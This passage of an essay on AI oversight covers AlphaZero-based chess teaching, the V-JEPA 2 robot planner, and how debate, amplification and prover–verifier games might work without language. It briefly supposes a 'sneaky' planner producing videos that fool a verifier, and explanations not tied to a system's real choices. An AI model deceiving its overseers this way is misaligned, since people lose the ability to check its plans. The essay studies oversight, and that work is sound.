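| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
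| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it to a more advanced square, where a Black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The player who studied this idea solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two of the four new ones afterward.

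Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The players may have improved only because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the study didn't include one.

The study also scored a puzzle as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so it measured how closely the players' moves matched the program's. If someone had picked positions that taught a bad habit, players who acquired the habit would have scored higher too. Chess players have some protection because they can work through the replies on a board, and opponents can punish bad moves. A doctor who studies a dozen patient records and the treatment a program chose for each has no comparable way to try out the alternatives.

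The grandmasters explained some of AlphaZero's moves in words. One said that a queen move was useful because it stopped a Black knight from advancing and protected a pawn. Another player could check that explanation, but it is the grandmaster's interpretation and may not be why AlphaZero chose the move. The method produces no written descriptions. Schut and colleagues wrote their own for some ideas, and warn that these may not capture the ideas fully. They also suggest that people in other fields might need new language to learn from a machine. Their study could do without it because chess champions are unusually good at learning from examples.

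### How a planner picks a movement without words

AlphaZero is given the exact rules of its game, but a robot in a kitchen has to learn what its movements will do. A network that predicts how a scene will change is called a world model. In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a design for such networks called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a vector that represents the coming scene instead of predicting each pixel. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, explains that this lets a network learn the path of a moving object without predicting the position of every blade of grass.

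They trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the vectors for the hidden parts. They then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, to predict how a given movement changes the scene. Neither stage used text. People tell the robot what to do by giving it a picture of the result they want, and it chooses each movement as follows:

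1. The first network turns the current camera image and the goal picture into vectors of 360,448 numbers each.
2. The planner generates 800 random movements. Seven numbers describe each one: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens or closes.
3. The second network predicts the scene vector that would follow each movement.
4. The planner keeps the ten movements whose predictions are closest to the goal, generates 800 more like them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
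5. The robot carries out the resulting movement, takes a new image and starts again.

The quantity it minimises is

$$\mathcal{E}(a) = \|P(a; s, z) - z_g\|_1,$$

where $a$ is the movement, $s$ the position of the arm, $z$ the vector for the current image and $z_g$ the vector for the goal. $P$ is the predicted vector, and the bars add up the differences between the two vectors, number by number.

In two laboratories absent from the training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. *World Models* (2026), a survey, presents V-JEPA 2 as a shift towards learning which aspects of the future are predictable. Another survey, *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), lists related designs for graphs, sequences, and images combined with text.

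In one respect, this planner is easier to understand than a language model. A person supplies its goal as a picture, and it chooses every movement because the predicted vector is close to that goal. But nobody can tell from the vector's 360,448 numbers which features of the scene made it close. The picture may also specify too much. A photograph of a cup on a shelf also shows the chair beside it, and nothing in the photograph indicates that the chair's position doesn't matter.

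### Rival videos in place of rival arguments

Suppose two copies of such a planner, Alice and Bob, debate how to move a full glass from a table to a shelf. Alice proposes carrying it over a laptop, Bob proposes carrying it around the laptop, and each shows the judge a video of the predicted result.

The planner doesn't compute a video, so Assran and colleagues trained a separate network to translate the scene vectors into images. The backgrounds came out blurred, and in one sequence the predicted cup ended slightly lower than the real one. They kept this network simple to make it more useful for inspecting the predictions. A more powerful network might produce sharper images by inventing details that the vectors don't contain, much as activation translators do in English.

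A planner that predicted video directly would avoid this step, but in Assran and colleagues' comparison, such a planner performed worse. They adapted Cosmos, a video-generation model, to control the same robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Cosmos never managed to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. This looks like a legibility tax on prediction, but the evidence is a single comparison run by the team that built V-JEPA 2-AC, and Cosmos was not designed to control robots.

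Even with perfect pictures, both videos would probably end with the glass safely on the shelf, because each planner searched for movements with that predicted ending. The search also tends to select movements that the network wrongly predicts will succeed. The planner evaluates 8,000 candidates for each movement. If all of them were bad but the network wrongly predicted success for 1%, the planner would choose among those 80.

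In English, Bob could object that the glass is full and the laptop is in the way. With video, he can only show Alice's plan ending in a spill. If he uses the same prediction network as Alice, he will get the same prediction for her plan, with no spill. If he uses a different network, the judge sees two incompatible videos of the same plan. She may know enough about liquids to choose between them, but people want debate for cases the judge can't settle from her own knowledge.

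Alice and Bob could narrow their dispute as in the debate over prime numbers, by finding the first frame where their predictions differ. The robot could then make that one movement while the judge watched. This would settle the point without words, provided someone could safely recreate the scene in the previous frame. It would not reveal an error that both predictions shared.

People can also choose between videos without hearing an argument for either one. In the method introduced by *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), and picks the better one. A network learns to predict the person's preferences, and its predictions become the agent's reward. The researchers picked the pairs of clips on which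 several such networks disagreed most, to make each choice informative. In some tasks, people found comparing clips easier than giving scores, and clips were significantly more helpful than single frames and took almost no longer to compare.

Clip comparison works for a backflip because the viewer can see everything that matters. The clips also record what the agent did, whereas a planner's video shows only what the planner predicts. Even a recording can mislead if it comes from a single camera, since a gripper that stops in front of a cup may look as if it is holding the cup. A rival could help by choosing a second camera angle, just as a debater in the digit game can reveal another pixel.

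### Asking with movements and checking with trials

Amplification needs an overseer who can ask subquestions. V-JEPA 2-AC accepts only pictures and movements, but an overseer can still ask what would follow from a given movement. Assran and colleagues ran the same sequence of arm movements through the network once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. The network predicted that the cup would move with the arm in the first case and stay where it was in the second. Comparing the predictions answers a question about what holds the cup up, though a person had to think of the question and express it as two movements.

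An overseer can also use pictures to split a task into steps. To have a robot move an object, Assran and colleagues gave it three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The robot worked towards the first for four movements, the second for ten and the third for four. An amplification overseer splits a question in a similar way, and one could train the planner on successful runs until it no longer needed the intermediate pictures.

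But completing a stage only moves the robot to a new position and gives the overseer no subanswer to combine with others. She also needs to be able to photograph every stage. A transit planner comparing two designs can ask an English-speaking model about likely capacity, but she has no picture of likely capacity to use as a goal.

In a prover–verifier game, a trial could replace a written solution. A helpful planner would look for movements that succeed, and a sneaky one would look for movements that fail even though the predicted video looks successful. The verifier would learn to tell the videos apart, and running each plan would supply the correct label. This keeps the adversary that makes the original game useful, and it requires no language. However, computing the movements for one attempt to move an object takes nearly five minutes, and every sneaky plan that fools the verifier ends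 in a real accident unless the trials take place in a simulator.

Trials also give weaker assurance than proofs. If a plan succeeds $n$ times in a row under fixed conditions, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After ten successes, the plan could still fail 26% of the time. Getting that figure down to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, and the figure applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Assran and colleagues found that moving the camera around the table changed the direction in which their network predicted the arm would move. They tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. A judge who saw only trials from that position would not know how reliable the robot was with the camera elsewhere.

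### What a video leaves out

A video of the arm going round the left side of a vase doesn't show why it went left. It may have been avoiding the vase, or the robots in its training videos may usually have gone left. An overseer can test the first explanation by removing the vase and having the planner choose again. If the arm still goes left, the vase was probably not the reason. The overseer can establish reasons this way without any words from the system, but only one at a time and only if somebody has thought of them.

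Other effects never appear in the picture, such as the heat of a pan, a hairline crack in a glass, or a program copying a password. Some visible effects may also be missing, because JEPA training encourages a network to leave out what it can't predict. A spark that occurs once in a thousand runs is unpredictable in the same way as a blade of grass, so a predicted video might omit both.

Long-run consequences are difficult for the planner to predict and for the judge to watch. Errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. In a separate test on kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2 was less accurate at predicting what a person would do next when it had to look more than a second ahead. Even if the predictions were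 perfect, nobody could watch twenty years of traffic under each of two transit plans. Someone would have to summarise it in a chart or a sentence such as "delays double in winter", which a rival could dispute.

A video also shows only one case, so it cannot establish that a robot never drops a glass or that it would stop if a child walked in. An overseer may care most about claims like these. A rival can refute such a claim with a video of one counterexample, but to accept it as true, the judge would have to rely on the rival's failure to find one.

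### Adding words afterwards

Developers have already attached language to these networks. In *VL-JEPA*, Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the embedding of a text that matches an image or video, without producing the text word by word. A small decoder turns the embedding into words only when someone needs them. Selective decoding reduced use of the decoder by a factor of about 2.85, with similar performance. The same embeddings can be used to classify videos, find a video that fits a description, and answer questions about a video.

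This training rewards text that fits the scene. A planner with such a component could accurately describe a cup beside a laptop without explaining its plan, because nothing in the training would tie its words to the search through 8,000 movements.

Assran and colleagues likewise connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, which then answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size. The network that plans the robot's movements is separate and plays no part in those answers. The researchers suggest connecting the planning network to a language model in future work so that people can state goals in words instead of pictures, but this would not make the network explain its plans in words.

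Their test on kitchen videos comes closer to putting a prediction into words. They trained a small network to name the next action, such as "wash sink", from a list of 97 verbs and 300 nouns. It received vectors for both the scene so far and the predicted scene one second later. Most of its accuracy came from the vectors for the scene so far. Adding the prediction improved the results only slightly, and using the prediction alone gave much worse results. The words for the next action therefore came mainly from the scene so far, and a judge who read "wash sink" would have learned little about the predicted scene.

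A program could produce a more useful report by recording the movements the planner considered, the predicted distance of each from the goal, and the one the planner chose. That record would be reasoning-faithful about the choice, because those distances determine it. Explaining why one movement scored better than another would still require translating the scene vectors.

### Would a more capable successor lack language?

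These limits would matter much more if systems like V-JEPA 2 replaced language models as the most capable kind of AI. LeCun and his co-authors describe learning to understand the world and act "largely by observation" as a major challenge for modern AI. Their robot gives some support to this approach, since it learned most of what it needed from video and the rest from 62 hours of robot footage. But it needs three pictures to move a cup, so it is weak evidence that similar systems will replace language models, which can write software and prove theorems.

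Google DeepMind makes the opposite working assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. It lists a shift to a new paradigm as one of two ways the assumption could be false. It makes the assumption partly because it wants safety measures that it could put in place at any time. Even if the assumption holds, future systems might not use language. Google DeepMind expects learning and search to be key parts of those systems, and V-JEPA 2-AC does both without having learned a language.

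*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also limits itself to the machine learning of its time and sets aside fundamentally different approaches. One of its tests for a safety proposal is whether the resulting system could do what people want advanced AI to do. That test suggests a commercial reason to expect a successor to talk, since people want to give instructions, ask questions and receive written work, and a system that supported none of these would lose many users to one that did. Assran and colleagues themselves think language may be a more natural way to give a robot its goals.

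A successor that first learned from video could also learn to speak later. V-JEPA 2's video network learned without text, yet it worked well once its developers connected it to a language model. A capable system with no language therefore seems less likely than one that plans in vectors and talks through an added component. Users would push developers to improve that component at the things users can check. Someone who asks a household robot to clear the table will notice if it misunderstands, but will find it much harder to tell whether its explanation for breaking a glass is false.
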